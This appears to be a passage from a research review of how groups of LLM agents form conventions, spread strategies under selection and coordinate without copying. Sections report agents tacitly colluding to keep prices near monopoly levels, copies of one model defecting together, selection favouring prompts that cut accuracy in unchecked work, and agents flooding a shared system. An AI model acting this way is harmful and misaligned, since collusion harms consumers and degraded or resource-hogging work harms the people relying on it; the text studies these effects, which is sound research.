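Flint and colleagues applied the method to eleven word pairs with social meaning, such as "her" and "his" or "old" and "young". They used four models: Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen's QwQ-32B. In simulated groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

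- It amplified some preferences. Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" from the start, and their groups chose it more often than single agents did.
- It created others. Agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- It reversed some. Agents of both models initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups tended to settle on "gay".

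The results also depended on the model. Llama groups almost always settled on the same word of a pair, while GPT-4o groups showed only mild preferences. Individually, the four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" and the other two on "his".

To make the comparison fair, the researchers added each model's initial preference to the minimal naming game, but it still predicted only amplification. Its agents' preferences never change with experience, so a neutral group has no reason to favour either word, and a group that leans towards one word has no reason to favour the other. Phi groups came closest to its predictions but still differed strongly for five of the eleven pairs. The model built from measured probabilities produced all three outcomes. It also matched actual LLM groups in the three cases checked,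 including a reversal in Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay".

Both models describe agents that meet in random pairs and update what they remember, but the agents follow different rules. The minimal naming game assumes a rule, which was good enough to predict that groups would converge, but not on which convention. It therefore seems sensible to use a theory's method for predicting group behavior from individual behavior, but to measure the individual rule rather than assume it. Measuring the rule matters more than classifying it as conformity, imitation or something else.

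Measuring a model's response to every possible memory quickly becomes impractical. Two words and a memory of ten interactions would give about 1.4 million states, and ten words with a memory of five would give more than ten billion. Flint and colleagues also had the models name a word before giving any reasons, so that they could read its probability directly. For an agent that reasons at length over web pages and tool outputs, a forecaster would have to summarise the context in a few numbers, as the β–h model does with the size of the majority. Such a summary can leave out details that matter, such as the order of two mismatches, which made a difference for Llama 3.1.

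### Larger groups are more predictable

Single agents built on GPT-4o showed no preference between "White" and "African". In groups, "African" became the convention in 59.9% of groups of 3, 72.0% of groups of 10, 98.1% of groups of 100 and virtually all groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can fill most memories in a small group with one word, but chance averages out in a large group. Since all agents start with empty memories, large groups then follow nearly the same path in every run.

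The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. It was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested pairs would expect the wrong word. A developer who tested GPT-4o in groups of ten would see "White" win more than a quarter of the time, although it would almost never win in a deployment of 1,000 agents.

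The typical number of rounds needed to reach agreement grew only logarithmically with group size. But large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "less" and "more", or between "old" and "young". The equation explains the failure with "less" and "more", because neither unanimous state is stable and the group drifts away from both.

In many other cases, both unanimous states are stable. The preprint reports this for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large group that starts with empty memories will always choose the favoured word, but a group that already uses the other word can keep it. The forecast is therefore certain only for agents that start with empty memories, which excludes those that inherit a shared notes page from their predecessors.

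Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these preferences still grew with group size. This version has not yet been tested for reversals.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could convert the rest.

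The share of committed agents needed to change a group's letter depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A Llama 3 group of 48 gave up its weaker letter when one agent (2%) was committed. A Llama 2 group changed only when 67% of its members were committed.

These figures are not fully comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had a memory of three interactions instead of five. Most of the tests also gave the group only 30 rounds to change, so a slow group would appear more resistant than it is. But the design alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

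In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was a committed minority of about 25%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) looked for the tipping point in groups of small open models. Among the seven models whose groups tipped, the smallest minority that worked was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. Two other models formed conventions that a 40% minority could not overturn. Applying the human figure to LLM agents would therefore overestimate the stability of some groups and underestimate that of others.

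### Networks and memory

In all of these experiments, any two agents could meet, but *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on the eight networks from Mason and Watts's search game, where each agent meets only three neighbours. Four of the networks are well mixed, with short paths between agents. The other four have longer paths and more tightly knit clusters. Agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The researchers ran 432 games of 1,600 interactions each.

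The number of letters in use fell quickly in both types of network, but many groups never got down to a single letter. The table shows how often partners matched at the end and how long the number of letters took to settle at its final level, including in groups that kept more than one.

| Network | Memory | Final match rate | Interactions before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
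| Well mixed | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memories left more letters in use in both types of network, and clustered networks kept more letters than well-mixed ones at every memory length. Clustered groups with long memories settled fastest, but different clusters settled on different letters. Agents in each cluster repeatedly saw their own letter succeed and had little reason to change. Agents that linked different clusters matched their partners least often, because they kept receiving conflicting signals.

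A high match rate between pairs of agents can therefore hide a divided group. If most agents interact only within their own cluster, they will usually match even when another cluster uses a different convention.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two rules for how agents choose. Under the first, an agent plays whatever its partners have played most often. Under the second, it repeats whatever has earned it the most points. The first rule fitted better at every memory length, which the researchers take as evidence that agents form beliefs about their partners. But an agent that simply copied the most common letter in its memory would make the same choices.

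Other models might well behave similarly. Given 240 of the recorded histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini each chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time. That does not guarantee similar group outcomes, because small differences in response can determine which word wins.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the groups in Ashery and colleagues' experiments may not have developed conventions spontaneously. Among other objections, they report that the software reduces both agents' word lists to the matched word after a match, which makes later matches on that word more likely and the convergence trivial.

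In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. They add that agreement within pairs does not explain agreement across the group, because different pairs can settle on different words. Later experiments by Flint and colleagues and by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert largely resolve this point. Their agents kept a plain record of recent interactions, with nothing deleted after a match, and many groups still reached full agreement.

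The objection that the models already knew the game from their training data is harder to dismiss. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked whether they recognised it. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat its choice after a success. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one choice. The agents could therefore be reproducing published findings, and their behaviour would look the same if they were not.

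Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and every answer was "one player". They argue that agents relying on the research literature would have assumed a population. This argument seems weak, because two-player coordination games are also common in textbooks. Models' answers about a game may also reveal little about how they play it, since Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name a game did not predict its behaviour.

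Leakage could explain why the groups converge, since a model could easily have learned from its training data to repeat a word after a success and switch after a failure. But knowing that such games end in agreement gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q, so this knowledge cannot explain the collective biases. Training data probably do contribute to those biases, because models learn associations with words and letters from text, but that is different from recalling the result of an experiment.

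The reply also cites the committed minorities, arguing that an agent following the textbook strategy would keep to the established word. This is not decisive, because an agent that imitates its recent partners would also give in to a minority, regardless of where it learned to imitate. The sizes of the tipping points are better evidence, because groups of agents reproducing the published human result should tip at around 25%, whereas these groups tipped at anywhere from 2% to 67%.

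Bin Tareaf's experiments show that some apparent conventions need no interaction. With five of the models, partners matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in a list of ten that every agent saw in the same order. The test detected agreement in these groups at 50 interactions, the earliest it could. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, the groups took 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still settled on the same names, so a shared prior favoured those names regardless of their position. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order can't have caused their results.

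Bin Tareaf also rewarded agents for choosing different names and reports that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form, which he takes as a sign that the finding is robust. But agents that keep matching when it loses them points are following a habit rather than pursuing their goal, as one would expect if they were replaying a familiar game.

The origin of the agents' rule matters to a forecaster mainly because it affects where the rule applies. If the agents follow the rule because they recognise the game, they may behave differently in a coding or research task where nobody has set out the payoffs.

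## Experiments in which successful strategies are copied

In the naming game, every word yields the same payoff once a group agrees on it, so success cannot favour one word over another. Strategies for real tasks usually differ in payoff, and models of payoff-biased imitation predict that those with higher payoffs will spread. These models do not specify who does the copying, which varies across experiments with LLM agents.

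### Copying by agents and selection from outside

Suppose an agent reads the logs of two predecessors and adopts the method of the one that scored higher. The agent has imitated success, which it could do only because it saw the scores. Now suppose a company runs 20 agents with different instructions, shuts down those that lose money and starts new ones with the instructions of the most profitable. The profitable method spreads here too, although no agent has seen another's results or changed its own behaviour.

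Researchers call both processes payoff-biased, and the same equations can describe both, but the difference matters for prevention. A developer can make success harder to imitate by hiding agents' scores from each other, but this won't stop a company from replacing unprofitable agents.

Agents chose what to copy in the search game of He and colleagues and the tournament of Jha and colleagues, but neither experiment gave clear evidence that they favoured successful peers. Most other experiments rely at least partly on selection imposed from outside the agents. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) combined outside selection with learning by the agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied outside selection alone.

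| Study | How successful strategies spread | Process tested |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues; Jha and colleagues | Agents see peers' payoffs and choose what to copy | Copying by agents |
| *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* | Agents see peers' payoffs, revise their strategies and vote on a common rule | Copying by agents, plus voting |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Experimenters keep the top half, and new agents adapt the survivors' strategies | Both |
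| Pilgrim and colleagues | A program replaces bankrupt agents with altered copies of profitable ones | Selection from outside |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Simulated users copy more successful users | Selection from outside |
| Huynh and colleagues | A calculation replaces less successful models with more successful ones | Selection from outside |

### Generosity over ten generations

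Vallinder and Hughes used the donor game, in which twelve agents built on the same model each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round, a program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. If everyone gives generously, everyone becomes richer, but an agent that accepts gifts and gives nothing can end up with even more. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so they cannot repay a gift directly. They do see how much their partner gave in its last turn as donor, so they can give less to stingy partners.

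After twelve rounds, the experimenters kept the six richest agents and replaced the rest. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote its own modified strategy. Because the new agents never saw an unsuccessful strategy, the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred successful ones.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five simulations of ten generations with each of three models. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, all five GPT-4o groups became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups showed no reliable trend, although all faced the same payoffs. The theory allows for both outcomes, because generous agents do better only if enough donors reward generosity. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. A forecaster would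 have needed to know how each model's agents treat stingy partners to predict whether generosity would rise or fall.

Runs with the same model also differed. Two of the five Claude groups failed to develop cooperation. In the first generation, their agents gave away 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful groups. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups whose initial generosity falls below some threshold end up with agents who give each other little. That would fit the theory, but five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because the two failures would be the two least generous groups one time in ten even if initial generosity made no difference.

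In another version, a donor could punish its partner by giving up units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. This option seemed to help the Claude groups and badly hurt the Gemini groups. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in only about one in 1,700, so if the option did help the Claude groups, it was probably as a threat.

A more basic problem is that generosity could have risen without any selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make any strategy more generous when rewriting it, generosity will rise even if the experimenters pick the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

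### A market whose rules the agents never learn

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to separate selection from such a rewriting bias. In each run, 20 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. A typical problem was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

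In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable agents at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the chosen agent's prompt, with some variation, for a new agent.

An agent breaks even at 80% accuracy in the accuracy market and at 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The first agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. In either market, they lost a little over 200 units per round on average, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in the fifth round. Prompts that produced more accurate answers should therefore spread in the accuracy market, and prompts that produced shorter answers should spread in the token market.

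The table shows the averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the neutral condition, agents neither earned nor paid anything. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents, so any trend must come from the rewriting or from chance. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but the rewriting could plausibly favor accuracy, since a model that varies a short prompt may well add advice to work carefully.

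The accuracy market's full gain of 57 points may therefore overstate the effect of selection. Its final lead of 27 points over the neutral condition is a better measure. The two conditions differed significantly in accuracy but not in token use. In the token market, selection worked against any such bias and still lowered accuracy to 10%.

Selection also made the population more uniform. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. In the accuracy market, descendants of about five founders survived on average, probably because the average agent eventually made a profit, which slowed the replacements. Agents in the token market were still losing money on average at the end, because they wrote 160 tokens per answer.

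### Why accuracy collapsed

The collapse in the token market required no intent. The agents weren't told the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was given no information about the market either. Some prompts happened to encourage brevity, and agents with those prompts lasted longer and were copied more often. By the final rounds, prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

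Accuracy fell because it is correlated with reply length, so selection on one also changes the other. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it could work through a problem only in its reply, and a short reply left little room for that. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from the market.

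Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how a population's average changes under selection. It covers both this side effect and the rewriting bias:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·δ)/w̄

Here z is a trait such as accuracy, w is the number of successors an agent leaves (counting itself if it survives), and δ is the change in the trait from an agent to its successor. The averages of z and w are z̄ and w̄. The covariance term gives the effect of selection, which depends on whether agents with more of the trait leave more successors, whatever the reason. The term with δ gives the effect of rewriting, which is the only effect left, apart from chance, when survival is random.

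Suppose half of the agents write long answers and get 80% right, while the other half write short answers and get 20% right. If each short-answer agent leaves 1.5 successors on average and each long-answer agent leaves 0.5, short-answer agents will make up 75% of the next population. Average accuracy falls from 50% to 35%, even though the market does not directly reward or penalize accuracy. The covariance term gives the same 15-point fall.

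*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation of this form to training a single model. Training that makes rewarded outputs more likely also strengthens or weakens other traits that tend to accompany those outputs.

An experimenter could thus have predicted the fall in accuracy by measuring the correlation before opening the market. Pilgrim and colleagues chose these two traits because researchers already knew they were correlated. Side effects are harder to predict when nobody thinks to measure the affected trait, and the Price equation can't help a forecaster decide which traits to measure.

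The result is narrow, since it comes from one model and one kind of task. It also depends on customers paying for wrong answers, which they would soon have stopped doing if they had checked the arithmetic. The danger is therefore greatest in work that nobody checks.

The agents did not coordinate, because none could see or affect another's work. A shared prior alone does not explain their common behaviour either, since the same model behaved in opposite ways in the two markets. When many deployed agents start to misbehave in the same way, investigators therefore need to check how operators choose and replace agents before concluding that the agents learned from each other.

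### When users copy successful users

Pilgrim's agents earned the same whatever the others did. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, payoffs depend on the rest of the group. The paper also goes beyond the donor game by letting different models compete and by using larger groups. A model first describes a strategy for a user who wants it to be, say, "altruistic" or "selfish". The researchers then have the strategy turned into code, which they can inspect in advance and run thousands of times without calling the model again. The strategies play three games:

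- In the public goods game, an agent can keep a point or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two points if at least half of the group contributes. Those who don't contribute keep an extra point.
- In the common pool game, agents draw on a stock that regrows. Greedy agents take twice as much as restrained ones.

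Each of 512 simulated users has a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. Users whose agents earn little tend to switch to the model and attitude of a more successful user. The table shows the results for a selection strength of 1 when each agent plays 16 games between updates. Welfare efficiency is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare efficiency |
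|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 63% |
| Public goods | 64 | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 19% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 54% | 90% |
| Common pool | 64 | 20% | 14% |

All three games end badly in large groups, and the payoffs largely explain why. An agent that contributes a point to the public good gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from each other by chance. If half of all agents are cooperative, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of cooperative agents, but almost no group of 64 does. Entirely cooperative groups earn a lot, so other users copy them.

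Agents have the most to lose in the common pool game. With the parameters in the paper's February 2026 version, if all agents show restraint, the stock regrows fully after each round and each agent earns 40 points over 20 rounds. If all are greedy, they empty the pool in the first round and earn four points each, then nothing afterwards.

A larger share of selfish users does not always lower welfare, however. When the researchers raised the selection strength from 0.25 to 4 in the common pool game with groups of four, the share of users with a collective attitude fell from 61% to 12%, but welfare efficiency rose from 83% to 94%. Users had switched to the selfish strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which do well in small groups even when everyone else is selfish too.

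The February version also reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when users asked for exploitative behaviour. For example, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the lowest possible payoff in the public goods game under such instructions, while groups using the older DeepSeek R1 did well.

Part of this difference may reflect how well models follow instructions. Mistral 7B, the weakest model tested, wrote much the same strategies whether users asked for collective or exploitative behaviour, so an exploitative user could do little damage with it. The current version of the paper covers only three recent models and does not compare them with older ones. The finding is therefore a reason to test new models in groups, but not good evidence of a general trend.

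### Whose success do people see?

Larger groups did worse in these simulations, but a larger population can do better if it consists of many small groups. In a game run by Huynh and colleagues, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120 units, of which an equal share is 20 units per player, then with probability p they lose everything they have kept. The researchers ran 3,950 games with five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. They then calculated which model would take over if copying followed the Fermi rule.

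The models themselves barely adapted to the payoffs. Four of them contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk, although this could only cost them money. Several correctly identified which choice paid better but kept contributing much as before. A population of such agents can still adapt if people replace one model with another.

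When people copy successful players, the strategy that spreads depends on whom they compare. For example, if five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, the group misses its target by two units. With a 90% risk of loss, the sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0, so someone who sees only this group would copy the player whose low contribution made it miss the target. All six would have kept 20 units if that player had also contributed 20.

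Suppose the same six players belong to a population of 30 who form groups at random, and everyone else contributes 20. A player who contributes a fair share is grouped with the one exception only 17% of the time and earns about 16.9 units on average. The exception still averages 2.2, so nobody has a reason to copy it.

The calculations with real models followed this pattern. In a population of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 under the same rules, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly the fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. Predicting the direction of change therefore requires knowing which results people see as well as what each strategy earns.

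### Fishing from a shared lake

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents see each other's success and decide for themselves how to respond. Ten agents fish from a lake, and each needs a fixed amount of fish per round to survive. Each round, they choose how hard to fish and may punish another agent. They also revise their personal strategies and vote on a common rule. A run ends when the fish run out, when the first agent starves or after 50 rounds.

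The paper presents payoff-biased imitation as its main evolutionary mechanism, but only the simple rule-based agents in its preliminary simulations follow a formula for it, the Fermi rule. The LLM agents only read about each other's effort and earnings. The researchers also built in the options to punish and vote, and gave each agent an initial strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Compete to harvest more than others".

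The agents came up with the later rules themselves. One group using DeepSeek-R1 began by agreeing that everyone should fish at full effort. By round 10 it had cut the target to 60%, and by round 40 it had added a common fund to keep poorer members alive.

To find out what helped groups survive, the researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B without information about peers' success, without the vote, and without both. The table shows the average number of rounds that groups survived. The paper doesn't state the average for the full system, but its other averages imply about 23 rounds.

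| Agents see peers' success | Agents vote on a rule | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16.2 |
| Yes | No | 17.6 |
| No | Yes | 27.1 |
| Yes | Yes | about 23 |

Voting affected survival much more than social learning did. Seeing peers' success helped little without a vote and seems to have shortened survival with one. This is plausible because the agent with the largest catch may be overfishing a lake that has not yet run low, and agents that copy it would hasten the collapse. Groups that started with selfish strategies lasted 38 rounds on average when they could vote but could not see each other's success. As in the search game and the tournament, it is unclear whether agents preferred to copy more successful agents.

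When fish regrew quickly, groups using DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while groups using GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds, largely regardless of their initial strategies.

### What payoffs can predict

The theory predicts best when one strategy earns more whatever the other agents do. In Pilgrim's markets, the prompts that should spread according to simple accounting did spread, and so did selfish strategies in large public goods groups. These predictions cover only the direction of change, however. To predict its speed in the markets, one would also need to know how closely a rewritten prompt matches the original in accuracy and length.

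Payoff rules alone poorly predict which model will win. In the February version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Claude Haiku 4.5 with exploitative instructions won 298 of 300 simulations with groups of 64. In the current version, where it competes with newer models from Google and OpenAI, selfish users of Claude Haiku 4.5 made up only 6% of the population in the public goods and collective risk games, while selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 66% and 79%, respectively.

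The researchers had also changed the prompts and the copying rule, so the new competitors may not be the only cause. Selfish strategies still prevailed in large groups in both versions. A forecaster could have predicted this result from the rules of the public goods game, but would have had to run the models' strategies against each other to find out which model's selfish strategies would win.

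## Coordination that arises without copying

Agents can act alike without seeing each other, or work out a joint strategy that nobody has shown them. Models of social learning start with an agent that sees what others do, so a forecaster who models only copying would miss both kinds of coordination.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

In an early version of a game-building experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time. Programmers who share code usually work on separate, named lines of development called branches. Eighteen of the 30 agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop".

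This looks like a convention. Whether it is evidence that agents influenced one another depends on how often a lone agent picks that name, which Anthropic doesn't report. If a lone agent picks it 60% of the time, 30 agents that never meet will produce 18 such branches on average, so influence isn't needed to explain the result. At 40%, chance alone would produce 18 or more in about 2% of groups. At 20%, that would happen in about two groups in a million.

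The agents started simultaneously, so they are unlikely to have influenced each other here. An agent that saw the branch name already in use would also have had a good reason to pick another, because branches are meant to keep work separate. Contact would then have reduced the number of matches.

The shared prior is clearer in a writing workshop where Anthropic gave the agents no guidance on subject matter. In several runs, agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs could not read each other's work, so the title almost certainly came from the model.

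Acting alike can also be harmful. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automatic requests, 30 times per second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Frequent requests might have worked for one agent, but they failed when all the agents tried the same thing.

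### The reflection problem

Members of a group may behave similarly because they influence one another, share characteristics or have a common environment. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski analysed the difficulty of distinguishing these causes in human groups, such as pupils whose grades resemble those of their classmates. He called it the reflection problem, because someone who knew nothing about mirrors could watch a person and a reflection move together and not know which was causing the other to move. For LLM agents, the main shared characteristic is the model, and the environment consists of the prompt, tools and files.

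An experimenter cannot tell from a group's average behaviour alone whether its agents influenced one another. Suppose an agent's probability of using a practice is c + J·x, where x is the share of the group using it, J measures influence, and c is the part due to the model and the environment. Once the group has settled, x = c + J·x, so x = c/(1−J). A share of 60% fits c = 0.6 with no influence, but it fits c = 0.3 and J = 0.5 equally well. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to change what the agents see or which agents take part. The table applies four such tests to the branch names.

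| Test | What the experimenter does | Result if only a shared prior matters | Result if agents follow each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated controls | Runs 30 agents that cannot see each other's branches | About 18 still choose the name | Fewer choose it |
| Staggered starts | Starts the agents one at a time | Early and late agents choose it equally often | Late agents choose whatever early ones in their run chose |
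| Altered displays | Shows agents invented branches with a different name | Choices stay the same | Choices move towards the displayed name |
| Mixed models | Replaces half of the agents with another model | Each model keeps its own favourite | The two models' choices converge |

Hashemi and colleagues combined the first two tests in their song experiment, where agents chose songs in sequence and one world showed no counts. For all 13 models, the worlds diverged more when agents could see counts, which a shared prior alone cannot explain. This is the clearest evidence that influence changes what copies of a model would otherwise do.

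Isolation alone is not always a sufficient control, because simply asking a model to think again may change its answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) therefore includes a condition in which agents reconsider an estimate without seeing peer messages, and counts only the change beyond what occurs in that condition as peer influence.

A common environment can be just as misleading. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines a simulation in which agents' beliefs about fake news had converged. Most of the convergence disappeared once the prompts stopped restricting how the agents could behave, so the instructions had produced much of what looked like a social process.

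### A scratchpad that was not private

Agents can also need contact to coordinate even when none of them copies another. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a store for intermediate results. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents. Two of the agents had to report the product of two numbers' digit sums, but each received only one of the numbers. In one run, the digit sums were 34 and 39, so neither agent could reach the answer, 1,326, alone.

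With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version, which another researcher built independently, they did so in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, no run succeeded in either version.

The agents therefore needed contact, but not an example to follow. In a run that the paper traces step by step, all four agents found the store empty and then saved their own results. The two partners looked again, found entries named after the quantities they lacked and read them. Each took a number from the other, but the habit of saving and checking came from the model and the prompt. A copying model that starts with no adopters predicts that nothing would happen.

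The environment helped the agents coordinate in two ways. The task text named the missing quantities, so the partners used matching labels without developing a convention. The prompt also told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs with this instruction but in only one of 50 without it, and both versions gave the same result. A developer reviewing the prompt would be unlikely to recognise that instruction as a cause of coordination.

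A shared prior can also make unrelated work look like an exchange of information. In the same run, the two agents with self-contained problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the later entry replaced the earlier one. The first agent then read the other's answer, judged it wrong for its own problem and ignored it. The researchers' basic measure counts this as one agent accessing another's information.

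### Reasoning about a copy of oneself

Agents may also be able to coordinate by predicting each other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on one-round games. Each agent saw a table of payoffs, knew that the other player ran on the same model, and chose without communicating or seeing any record of earlier games. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

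The results were scored so that 0 matches the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-5.6 Luna scored around 0.5 in this game, so its copies cooperated at least part of the time. An agent might reason that a copy of itself will make the same decision, which leaves joint cooperation and joint defection as the only realistic outcomes. But Sinishaw and colleagues report no comparison with agents that believed they faced a different model, so the agents may simply tend to cooperate with anyone.

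Identical reasoning hurts players when they need to choose different actions. Several of the smaller open models scored below −0.5 in such games, close to the worst possible result, though the two commercial models did much better. The open models also struggled in games between teams of two or three agents. When agents had three actions, most open models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of team game. The commercial models were not tested in teams, so it is unclear whether their success with one copy would extend to a group.

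*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies such results using Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, options that stand out enough for people to choose them without communicating. When the agents are copies of one model, a focal point is hard to distinguish from a shared prior. An agent may choose the obvious option because it expects the other agent to do so, or because it would choose that option anyway. Games that reward players for choosing differently from each other, like the dropped telephone call, help distinguish these two reasons.

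Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copying takes at least one round, so it could explain defections that followed the first one but not defections in the same round. Identical reasoning about when cooperation is no longer worthwhile would explain the timing, but so would an exchange of messages. Anthropic doesn't describe a version without communication that could rule out the messages as the cause.

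### Sellers that keep prices high

The most developed evidence of strategic behaviour comes from markets in which agents set prices. The earliest prominent result is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), where two GPT-4 agents each set prices for their own firm over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should cooperate.

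The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, and one version of the instructions brought their profits close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

Game theory explains how sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. In a similar market with four sellers, described by Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each firm earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, while each of the others drops to 0.08. If the cut starts a permanent price war, everyone then earns about 0.08. Holding the high price is better for a firm that values next round's profit at more than

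(0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 54%

of the same profit now. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a threshold of this form for two sellers and extend it to cuts that a rival may not notice. If rivals had only a 50% chance of detecting the cut in Lee's market, the threshold would rise to 70%.

Payoff-biased imitation instead predicts that prices will fall, because the firm that cuts its price earns the most and imitators would copy it. Agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Lee saw their rivals' prices but not their profits, which makes it harder to copy the most profitable firm. That may explain why imitation did not drive prices down, but not why they rose above the competitive level.

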